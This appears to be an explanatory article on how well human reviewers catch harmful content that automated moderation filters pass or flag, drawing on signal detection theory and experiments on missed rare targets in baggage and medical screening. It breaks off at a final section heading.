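# How reliable human reviewers are as the last line behind automated content filters

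## Where people stand behind an automated filter

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages, images and chatbot conversations an online service will carry, and what to do about the rest. Large services handle too much material for people to read it all, so they run automated classifiers over what users write or upload and employ people to settle the cases the classifiers leave open. Companies tend to present these people as a safeguard. When Meta announced a larger role for AI in enforcing the rules of Facebook and Instagram, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promised that "people will remain at the center of our approach".

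How much protection human reviewers provide depends partly on psychology: how often they overlook harmful items that turn up rarely, how an automated verdict affects their judgment, and how well they hold up over a long shift. It also depends on how items reach them, which comes first here because reviewers cannot catch an item they never receive.

### The path of one item

An automated classifier, or filter, gives a post a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule. The score does not itself affect the post. Meta (2022) described using one model to predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate software to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team.

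The simplest rule for that second step uses two cut-offs. The software blocks items that score above the upper one, passes items that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Muric and Minton (2026) worked out the arithmetic of this rule in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same arrangement, with automatic removal when the system's confidence is very high and human review when it is lower. The items sent to a person make up the flagged queue, and the items the filter lets through make up the passed stream.

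Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 2% of items scored 0.02 are harmful. The expected number of harmful items below the lower cut-off is then the sum of the scores of all items below it. If the lower cut-off is 0.05, ten thousand posts scored 0.02 contain about 200 harmful ones that no reviewer sees. Muric and Minton assume a reviewer who never errs, so none of these misses come from reviewer error. Moving the upper cut-off does not reduce them; it only changes how many harmless items the software blocks without review.

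A filter's scores are less likely to be calibrated when users are trying to get past it. Filter evasion, the deliberate shaping of content so that a filter passes it, makes the scores wrong. A post that should score 0.9 might score 0.02, so the sum of the scores no longer gives an accurate count of the violating posts that got through.

In practice the lower cut-off depends heavily on staffing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a system that ranks posts by their hate score and has moderators read down from the top. The share of posts that moderators see depends on how many of them there are, how fast they read, how long they work and how many posts there are in total. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, on average 38% broke no rule against hate speech, because they were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. Platforms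 may also rank by more than the score. Meta (2024) listed three factors that decide what its reviewers see first: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the item is spreading, and how likely it is to violate the rules.

Companies have recently begun to place a second, more capable model between the first filter and the reviewer. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses to filter low-quality rather than harmful content. Small models decide the easy cases. A larger model that processes both image and text scores the uncertain ones, passes those below a threshold and sends the rest to people. It passes 42% of the uncertain items, compared with 20% for the previous model, and wrongly passes an estimated 13% of the uncertain items that are low-quality. Review productivity rose by about a quarter because people saw fewer items.

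Meta is moving the same way on a much larger scale. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company planned to shift more than 90% of review work for certain formats to AI by the end of the year. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Meta staff described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional.

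### Counting what a filter catches

A worked example helps to fix the measures. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a deliberately crude filter that removes comments on the basis of ten keywords. They ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, which human annotators had already labelled as toxic or not. In rounded numbers, it did this:

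| | Filter removed | Filter passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 33,000 | 67,000 | 100,000 |
| Not toxic | 24,000 | 1,576,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | 57,000 | 1,643,000 | 1,700,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items in a stream that are harmful, here 100,000 toxic comments out of 1.7 million, or 5.9%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, 33,000 out of 100,000, or 33%. The miss rate is the other 67%. Precision is the share of removed items that are harmful, 33,000 out of 57,000, or 58%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly removes, 24,000 out of 1.6 million, or 1.5%.

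This filter's plain accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is nearly 95%, only slightly above the 94% that a filter would score by passing every comment. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which asks for "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation.

Authors name these quantities differently. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the prevalence of toxic comments in the passed stream, which is 4.1% here, while Gao and colleagues use it for the miss rate, which is 67%. A company that quotes only the prevalence does not disclose what share of toxic comments its filter misses.

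Suppose the filter sent the 57,000 comments it flagged to reviewers instead of removing them, and the reviewers made no mistakes. They would release the 24,000 harmless comments, and precision would rise to 100%. Recall would stay at 33%, because the reviewers would never see the 67,000 toxic comments that the filter passed. If they wrongly released one in five of the toxic comments they reviewed, recall would drop to about 26%. The combined recall of a filter and its reviewers is the filter's recall multiplied by the share of flagged harmful comments that the reviewers recognise, so reviewers who see only flagged comments can't raise recall above the filter's own, and their mistakes lower it.

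In the example, more than half of the comments a reviewer sees in the flagged queue are toxic, compared with about one in 25 in the passed stream. On real platforms, the share in the passed stream is usually far lower. Wei and colleagues give one in a thousand as a typical figure for violations that a system has missed. When violations are that rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true finds.

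### How a person comes to see an item

A flag from the filter is one way. The other three can reach into the passed stream, each with its own gaps.

User reports are the oldest way for content to reach human reviewers. According to Meta, its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on reported content, much of it trivial or harmless. The company now ranks reports alongside the filter's own detections and lets software settle some of them without human review. Reports also depend on someone objecting to the content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that some users do not report content they went looking for, and that rare kinds of harm draw too few reports to track. At Pinterest they found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured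 prevalence of violations. The gap between reports and actual violations is probably wider for chatbots, because no bystander sees the conversation and a user who wants help with something harmful has no reason to report getting it.

A random sample has no such bias. For Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), staff label a sample of content views on Facebook and Instagram and calculate the share that showed violating material. They count views rather than posts because one post may have a million viewers or none. An estimate of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity would mean 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

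The rarer the harm, the more items people must label to measure it. By the usual formula, estimating a prevalence of 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,200 labelled items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it takes about 96,000. Wei and colleagues could cut the labelling by up to half by sorting comments into bands with a classifier and then concentrating on the bands where the answer was least certain. Meta reports only an upper limit on prevalence for its rarest violations. Sampling measures the harm in the content that the filter passed but removes little of it, because labellers find only the few harmful items in the sample.

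Machines are also taking over part of this work. At Pinterest a language model now labels the daily samples, about 15 times faster than human review and at less than a tenth of the cost, while experts write the policy, check the model against items they have labelled themselves and decide doubtful cases. Dobi and colleagues show that this checking matters because even a low error rate can distort the results. When one item in a thousand is harmful, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand produces about as many false positives as true ones, and the measured prevalence nearly doubles. In March 2026 Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it would also use AI tools in measuring prevalence.

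Investigations start from a lead. *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the investigators at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and openly available information as sources of leads. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work "a safety net" for harms that the company's routine detection did not catch. In one case, a commercial operation ran more than a hundred social media accounts for political clients and used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment. A single request of that sort may look innocent, and the pattern shows up only across many conversations. To find such patterns, the investigators used software that summarises conversations in bulk. An investigation can expose evasion that a filter would keep missing, but the number of operations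 that left no lead is unknown.

### Three jobs called human review

Most people picture human reviewers checking what the filter has flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for more detailed review. Reviewers in this role typically err by dismissing a real violation or punishing an innocent user.

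People who label samples, handle user reports and run investigations look for harm in the content the filter has passed. The filter's scores either don't help them find the right item or steer them away from it. This is the only one of the three jobs that can catch an evasion that has already worked. It also affects how the filter develops, because platforms train their filters on reviewers' decisions, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains. If nearly all of those decisions concern flagged items, the filter learns little about what it misses. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining of this kind can amplify blind spots. Pinterest addresses this by recording each passed item's probability of entering an audit and weighting the result accordingly, so an item that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of inspection counts as a hundred items in the estimate of misses.

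Deciding what to do about a confirmed case takes different skills again. The reviewer can already see the harm and must judge intent, danger and what response would be proportionate. Escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more time or authority, happens mostly at this stage. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured risk criteria, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. Meta keeps people in charge of final appeals over disabled accounts and referrals to law enforcement, even as it automates the earlier steps.

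Published figures on moderation often measure something other than what readers assume. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. Those numbers cover wrongful bans only among users who appealed, and they don't cover harmful users whom nobody flagged. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook, but this covers only content the company had already acted on, so it also leaves out harmful content the company missed. Outsiders may not know whether a person took part in a decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) has to infer this from timing, treating labels that appear within seconds as automated and labels that take hours or days as human.

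### Why baggage and X-rays come into it

Much of what researchers know about how people search for rare targets comes from studying airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of bags, and radiologists, who look for cancer in scans. Their central difficulty, like the content reviewer's, is finding the occasional item that matters a great deal in a long run of harmless material. Their work also has definite right answers. Opening a bag shows whether it contains a knife, and a biopsy or later diagnosis settles most doubts about a scan. Researchers can therefore count misses with some confidence, and they can plant a target and see who finds it.

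Reviewers of posts and chats mostly read language and judge it against a written policy that requires interpretation. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) observe in *TAR on Social Media* that whether a post is acceptable often depends on its cultural, regional and temporal context. The number of violations counted can also depend on how reviewers interpret the policy. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. A miss in content review may therefore be an oversight or a disagreement about the rule, and studies of inspectors are informative only about oversights. Those studies probably apply best to reviewers who sample content the filter has passed, where harm is about as rare as weapons in luggage or tumours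 in a screening clinic, and less well to reviewers of flagged content, where half the items may be violations.

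## What theory predicts when harmful items are rare

Baggage screeners, radiologists and content reviewers all make yes-or-no judgments about ambiguous material. The standard mathematical account of such decisions is signal detection theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* lists baggage screening and the reading of medical images among its applications. The theory treats people's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones as separate from their readiness to answer "harmful". When harmful items are rare, people should become less ready to answer "harmful" while their ability stays the same, but that change alone can make them miss a very large share of the harmful items.

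### Sensitivity and criterion

In the theory, a reviewer reduces everything about an item (its wording, target and context) to a single score, the strength of the evidence that it is harmful. Harmful items score higher on average than harmless ones, but scores vary within each group and the two bell curves overlap, so an angry joke may score higher than a politely worded threat. The reviewer calls an item harmful when its score exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

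Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Landy's derivation implies that a reviewer with a d′ of 2, shown one harmful and one harmless post side by side, would pick out the harmful one 92% of the time. For a given d′, moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, stress that people cannot reduce misses this way without raising more false alarms.

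Researchers can calculate both quantities from a person's answers. They convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve, and the difference between them is d′. In Landy's example, an observer who detects 47 of 60 signals and wrongly reports a signal in 21 of 60 blanks has a d′ of about 1.17. The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which is doubtful for content because harmful posts range from open slurs to coded hints. Where the assumption fails, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity.

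### The best cut-off at 1% prevalence

An ideal observer chooses the answer with the higher average payoff. If an item is harmful, answering "harmful" instead of "harmless" gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, the same answer forfeits the value of a correct pass and incurs the cost of a false alarm. Combining these stakes with the prevalence, p, gives a rule: answer "harmful" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one, where

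β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first bracket is the odds that an item is harmless before the reviewer looks at it, and the second is the ratio of the stakes. The best cut-off on the evidence scale is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, measured from the centre of the harmless curve.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and payoffs that treat both errors alike, β is 1 if half the items are harmful. The cut-off then lies midway between the curves, and the reviewer misses 16% of harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. If 1% are harmful, β is 99 and the cut-off moves to 3.3. The harmful curve is centred on 2, so the reviewer flags only items that look at least 1.3 standard deviations worse than a typical harmful item. The ideal observer therefore misses about 90% of harmful items.

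This cut-off produces the fewest total errors. With 100 harmful items among 10,000, the reviewer misses about 90 and raises about 5 false alarms. The midway cut-off would reduce the misses to 16 but produce 1,571 false alarms, while passing everything unread would produce 100 errors. An employer who graded reviewers on accuracy would therefore reward them for missing about 90% of harmful items.

Better discrimination helps a good deal. At the same prevalence and payoffs, an ideal observer with a d′ of 3 misses about half of the harmful items, and one with a d′ of 4 misses a fifth. The other way to lower the miss rate is to change the stakes. To bring β back to 1, the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss has to be 99 times the value of a correct pass plus the cost of a false alarm. With a d′ of 2, the ideal observer's errors in 10,000 items would be:

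| How many times more a miss counts | β | Misses among 100 harmful items | False alarms among 9,900 harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 56 | 158 |
| 99 | 1 | 16 | 1,571 |

Landy notes that airport screeners and radiologists have reason to use a strict cut-off because targets are rare, and a lenient one because a miss can do serious harm. Content reviewers are in a similar position, but the stakes also vary within a single queue. A reviewer who applies the same standard of evidence to insults and credible threats will either act on insults with too little evidence or require too much evidence to act on threats.

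Landy reports that people typically shift their criterion in the right direction but by less than the formula requires, whether the experimenter changes the prevalence or the payoffs. One proposed explanation is that people work with distorted probabilities; Lynn and colleagues describe a tendency to overestimate how often rare events occur. Another is that the evidence does not follow a bell curve, in which case people's criterion may be closer to optimal than it looks.

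The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what a reviewer will do. Laboratory observers miss about 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, which corresponds to a β of only about 2.6 for someone with a d′ of 2. Because people adjust so little to low prevalence, they miss fewer harmful items when harm is rare. But they don't easily adapt to changed payoffs either, which probably limits what an employer can achieve by telling reviewers that misses are serious.

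The prediction that rarity shifts the criterion but not sensitivity has held up well in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of displays held a target with searches in which about half did. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the difference in sensitivity was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, where much content review takes place.

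The formula also assumes that reviewers know p, but they have to learn it on the job. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that people learn how rare targets are by being told repeatedly that nothing was there. If so, reviewers who seldom hear whether a decision was correct may show a weaker effect than laboratory volunteers. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they begin to count more things as targets.

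### Giving up the search

Some items, such as a long chat, a video or an account's history, can't be taken in all at once. A reviewer has to search them, and can miss the harm by stopping before reaching it. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that prevalence affects two thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence a searcher needs before calling something the target, and the quitting threshold is how long they search before answering that there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and stop sooner.

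Wolfe and Van Wert wanted to rule out a simpler explanation, that people who repeatedly answer "absent" become fast and careless. If so, people who nearly always answer "present" should become fast and careless too. In a simulated baggage search with targets in 98% of bags, false alarms rose and the rare "absent" answers became much slower, but "present" answers came no faster. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and response times for "absent" answers changed with prevalence, while d′ and response times for "present" answers did not.

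How quickly people find targets also affects how long they search when there is nothing to find. In the experiments in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked eye movements and added a target to the display partway through a search, which let them control how early people could find it. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target more than three seconds sooner than without the manipulation, a drop of about 25%. They also looked at fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. If reading works the same way, reviewers who mostly see blatant violations will learn to stop early and will be more likely to miss a harmful request that a user has buried deep in a long conversation.

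Psychologists still disagree about the model, which assumes that people answer "absent" whenever they end a search without finding a target. Peltier and Becker (2017) question this assumption in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, because the many false alarms at high prevalence suggest that people sometimes give up and guess "present". In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people monitor a constantly changing display, which has no separate trials to quit. People still missed more targets when targets were rare, which the researchers attribute to the amount of evidence people need before they respond to an item. Reviewing a short post is probably closer to this monitoring task, since a reviewer reads the post in a few seconds and has little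 to gain by stopping early.

### A million items

Suppose a service handles a million items, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The filter would sort them like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged queue | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| Passed stream | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 | 0.0005% |
| All items | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

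The filter makes harmful items 94 times more common in the queue than in the original stream, but fewer than one flagged item in a hundred is still harmful. Reviewers therefore face about the same prevalence as the ideal observer who missed 90%.

If the service removes flagged items only after a reviewer confirms them, and reviewers miss 30% of the harmful items they see, the service stops 66.5 of the 100 harmful items on average. Of the 33.5 that stay up, the filter missed 5 and the reviewers released 28.5. Removing every flagged item automatically would stop 95 harmful items but also take down 9,999 harmless ones. If their d′ is 2, reviewers who miss 30% of harmful items wrongly confirm 7% of harmless ones, so they would remove about 700 of those harmless items along with the 66.5 harmful ones. Their d′ may well be lower in this queue than elsewhere, because the harmless items in it resemble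 harmful ones closely enough to have been flagged.

A service that uses human reviewers might do better with a filter that catches less. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed automatic alarms in aircraft, factories and power plants, where a person checks the situation after each alert. Designers usually chose the alarm setting that gave the best detection and false-alarm rates for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results for the machine and the person together, and that choosing a setting with the person's workload in mind can bring large gains.

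To apply the same reasoning to the million items, suppose the service raises the filter's cut-off until its recall drops to 90%. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.36%. The queue shrinks to about 3,670 items, of which 2.5% are harmful, and the same staff can spend nearly three times as long on each. Ten harmful items now pass the filter unseen instead of five, but the service still stops more harm than before if its reviewers miss fewer than 26% of the harmful items they see.

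### What a clean sample proves

To find out what the filter has missed, the service can have people label a random sample of the items that passed. A sample of 10,000 items would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average, so about 95% of such samples would contain none.

A sample with no harmful items still puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, an approximation called the rule of three. For a sample of 10,000 with no harmful items, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000.

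Applied to 989,906 passed items, that limit allows for up to 297 harmful ones. Wei and colleagues point out that recall can be calculated from the number of violations acted on and the prevalence of violations. Here the filter flagged 95 harmful items, so a clean sample is compatible with any recall from about 24% to 100%. To show that no more than ten harmful items had passed, the service would have to label nearly 300,000 items and find none harmful.

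These figures also assume that the labellers catch every harmful item. If they miss 30% of the harmful items in the sample, the limit rises to 4.3 in 10,000. They may miss far more, because only about one item in 198,000 is harmful. At that prevalence, an ideal observer with equal payoffs and a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would label almost nothing as harmful. Using a classifier's scores to guide sampling, as Wei and colleagues did, helps less with finding posts that evade the filter, because those posts score as low as harmless ones.

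### When the same items fool filter and reviewer

Suppose the service had enough reviewers to read everything, and either the filter or a reviewer could stop an item. The filter misses 5% of harmful items and the reviewers miss 30%. If their errors are independent, 1.5% of harmful items would get past both (5% × 30%). Independence here means that reviewers miss 30% of the harmful items the filter missed, the same share as for harmful items in general.

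If reviewers also miss the five harmful items that the filter missed, all five get through, and the reviewers have read 989,906 passed items without catching anything. If the overlap is only partial, with a correlation of 0.2 between the filter's misses and the reviewers' misses, 3.5 harmful items in 100 escape both checks, more than twice as many as if the misses were independent.

When a reviewer has to confirm each flag, overlap between the reviewers' misses and the filter's has the opposite effect and increases the number of harmful items stopped. The figure of 66.5 comes from assuming that reviewers miss 30% of the items the filter caught. If they instead miss 30 of all 100 harmful items, including the five the filter passed, they release only 25 of the 95 in the queue, and the service stops 70. Reviewers could therefore do slightly better on flagged items because they share a blind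 spot with the filter.

How much the errors overlap depends on the method of evasion. Odd spelling may defeat a filter but is obvious to any reader, whereas a dangerous question worded like a nurse's routine query could fool both. Training tends to increase the overlap, since platforms train filters on reviewers' past decisions, including the wrong ones. Sorkin and Woods allowed for some overlap by modelling the person and the machine as monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels". *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the word "diversity", which in reliability engineering means that the parts of a system tend to fail on different cases.

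Adding reviewers probably helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If two people each miss 30% of the harmful items in a queue, independent errors would leave only 9% missed by both. But two people working through the same sparse queue will probably both adopt a strict criterion for flagging items and release the same borderline ones. In experiments, majority votes have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect.

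To measure the overlap between the filter and reviewers, a service needs a set of harmful items known to have passed the filter. In the example, random sampling would find about one such item in every 198,000 labelled, so the service would have to gather them from user reports and investigations or write them itself.

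## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, reported that people miss about 30% of targets when targets appear in 1% of displays. Psychologists who study search usually put a target in half of their displays. This saves time, because half the displays then test whether the volunteer can find a target, but few inspection jobs have targets that often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner kept the task the same and changed how often a target appeared.

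### Tools, guns and knives

In one experiment, volunteers looked for a tool in a cluttered picture of everyday objects, answered "present" or "absent", and learned after each answer whether they were right. When half the pictures contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

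People who search at 1% prevalence also see few targets in total, so they might do badly for lack of practice. A control experiment separated prevalence from the number of targets people had seen, and people still missed 41% of rare targets, compared with 11% of common ones. The miss rate for rare targets was 30% in another experiment, which suggests how much these figures vary between small groups of volunteers.

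In a further experiment, volunteers looked for several kinds of target at once, some much rarer than others. They missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. Regularly finding common targets did not stop people from missing the rare ones. Similarly, if half the items in a flagged queue break a rule, but nearly all of those are spam or insults, reviewers may still be poor at noticing the occasional credible threat.

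*How did I miss that?* describes a later experiment in which twelve people looked both for specific objects and for anything that belonged to a broader category. When four targets in five were specific objects, people missed 5% of those and 37.5% of the category targets. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. So people find loosely defined targets harder even when they are as common as specific ones, and rarity makes them harder still. Much of a moderation policy consists of loose categories, such as threats, harassment or encouragement of self-harm, so this may be the laboratory result closest to a reviewer's task.

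Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) used more realistic images in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. People searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and missed 46% of them at low prevalence. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract on the baggage work, reports that people missed 18% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%. When targets were common, people missed more than twice as many in the bags as in the pictures of tools, so the bag images were harder to search. Lowering the prevalence raised the miss rate by a similar amount in both tasks, 22 percentage points for the bags and 23 for the tools.

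The abstract also describes an experiment in which two people independently searched the same sequence of bags. The pairs did only slightly better than single searchers. If their errors were independent, two people who each missed 40% of weapons would both miss the same weapon only 16% of the time, but the extra misses that came with low prevalence tended to fall on the same bags, as expected if both people used a strict criterion.

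### Whether people saw the target

Wolfe and his colleagues suspected that people who keep correctly answering "absent" search for less and less time, until they quit before reaching the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people often did notice the target, but only after pressing the wrong key. A reviewer who never notices a threat needs different help from one who notices it a moment after clicking "allow".

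They gave 20 young adults a similar search, for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit and vegetables, clothing and birds. Each person worked through 200 displays at a prevalence of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Half of the volunteers could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. The share of targets missed was:

| Prevalence | Group without the correction key | Group with the key, before corrections | Group with the key, after corrections |
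|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups performed about equally well before corrections. At 2% prevalence, people with the correction key used it to reverse nearly two-thirds of their misses, and 94% of all corrections reversed a miss. People in the group without the key also seem to have noticed their misses at some level. After missing a rare target, they were about a sixth of a second slower on the next display than they had been just before the target, although nobody had told them that they had missed anything.

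Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data support a weaker claim. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as prevalence fell. That rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten volunteers in each group, and only 20 targets per volunteer in the long block, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

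The first group's averages also fit the theory of a shifting criterion well. Under the signal detection formulas, sensitivity (d′) is about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion becomes stricter by about 0.8 standard deviations from 50% to 2% prevalence. An ideal observer who cared equally about both kinds of error would have tightened it by slightly more than 1 standard deviation. The close match in sensitivity is partly luck, because the whole group made only four to seven false alarms in each block. That is also too few to tell whether participants required stronger evidence or habitually pressed "absent".

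A high d′ also means the task was easy, and almost anyone who looked straight at a tool would recognize it. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) therefore used harder displays, including simulated luggage, in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. People could again take back their last answer, and they fixed some slips, but they still missed many more targets when targets were rare. A correction key helps people who saw the target but answered too fast, not people who never looked at the knife or mistook it for an umbrella handle.

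Eye-movement recordings suggest that people often miss rare targets because they don't look at them. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each display as prevalence falls. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many of the misses at low prevalence to people answering "absent" without inspecting the target. This fits the quitting threshold in Wolfe and Van Wert's account. The motor explanation, that people press "absent" out of habit, still has a smaller role. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that it explains the effect in some circumstances.

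In the baggage experiments, people still missed 40% of the weapons at 2% prevalence even when the software slowed them down. It issued a "speeding ticket", a warning that appeared when someone's "absent" answers became too quick, and this slowed those answers by about 0.7 seconds. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that this result might not rule out haste as the cause, because watching the clock competes with the search, people may simply have started searching later, and the delay may have been too short to break the habit. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay before answering did reduce the shift in criterion. A platform that made its reviewers keep each post on the screen for a minimum time could not count on fewer misses, since a person can wait without reading.

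For moderation, the dispute probably matters most where the work is fastest. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Reviewers who clear short posts with a keystroke work more like the volunteers, and could plausibly correct some of their misses if they had an easy way to undo their last decision. Someone who spends ten minutes on a chatbot user's history is unlikely to miss a violation by pressing the wrong key.

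### Items rarer than one in a thousand

Few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, because showing each person enough targets would take too long. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers needed about 80 minutes for 1,400 displays. At that pace, showing one person 20 targets would take 19 hours at a prevalence of 0.1% and 190 hours at 0.01%.

For *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used records from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players inspect simulated X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items. The records covered 78 kinds of item and millions of searches, but the exact number is unclear. *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), Duke University's account of the research on Medical Xpress, gives 20 million bags, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million trials. Both accounts report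 that players missed 8% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches and 73% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Thirty kinds of item were in the rarer group.

Across all the items, the detection rate followed the logarithm of the item's frequency. In a relation of this kind, a drop in frequency from 1% to 0.1% lowers detection by about as many percentage points as a drop from 10% to 1%. The adjusted R² was 0.92, which means that frequency alone accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in detection between items. The curve has to flatten eventually because the detection rate can't fall below zero, but within the game's range, detection kept falling as items became rarer.

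Half of the bags in the game contained something prohibited, so players found things often, and Mitroff argued that a general lapse of vigilance could not explain the result. The players responded to the rarity of each particular item, as the volunteers in the mixed-target experiment of 2005 had. In medical screening, too, a particular sign can be much rarer than the disease. Cancer is present in about 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, one specific sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

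Content review does too, so reviewers could miss considerably more of the harmful items in a flagged queue. In the example of a million items, the filter flagged 95 harmful ones and the service stopped 66.5 of them. If those 95 are spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, each kind makes up less than 0.1% of the queue. If reviewers missed items that rare as often as the game's players did, the service would stop only about 26. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because one careful reading of a post can reveal several kinds of harm, whereas a player has to recognise the shape of each object separately. It still seems unwise to judge a reviewer's task by the combined prevalence of all violations.

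The game data have weaknesses that a laboratory would have avoided. Nobody assigned frequencies to items at random, so some rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Players also had less practice with the rare items, the problem that the 2005 control experiment was meant to remove. The lack of practice hardly matters for predicting misses, since moderators also have least practice with the rarest harms, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, because someone who misses an item for that reason might need only to see more examples. Mitroff's team also acknowledged, in Medical Xpress' *Crowdsourcing with mobile apps brings 'big data' to psychological research* (2014), that researchers who collect data this way cannot control who is playing.

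### The results taken together

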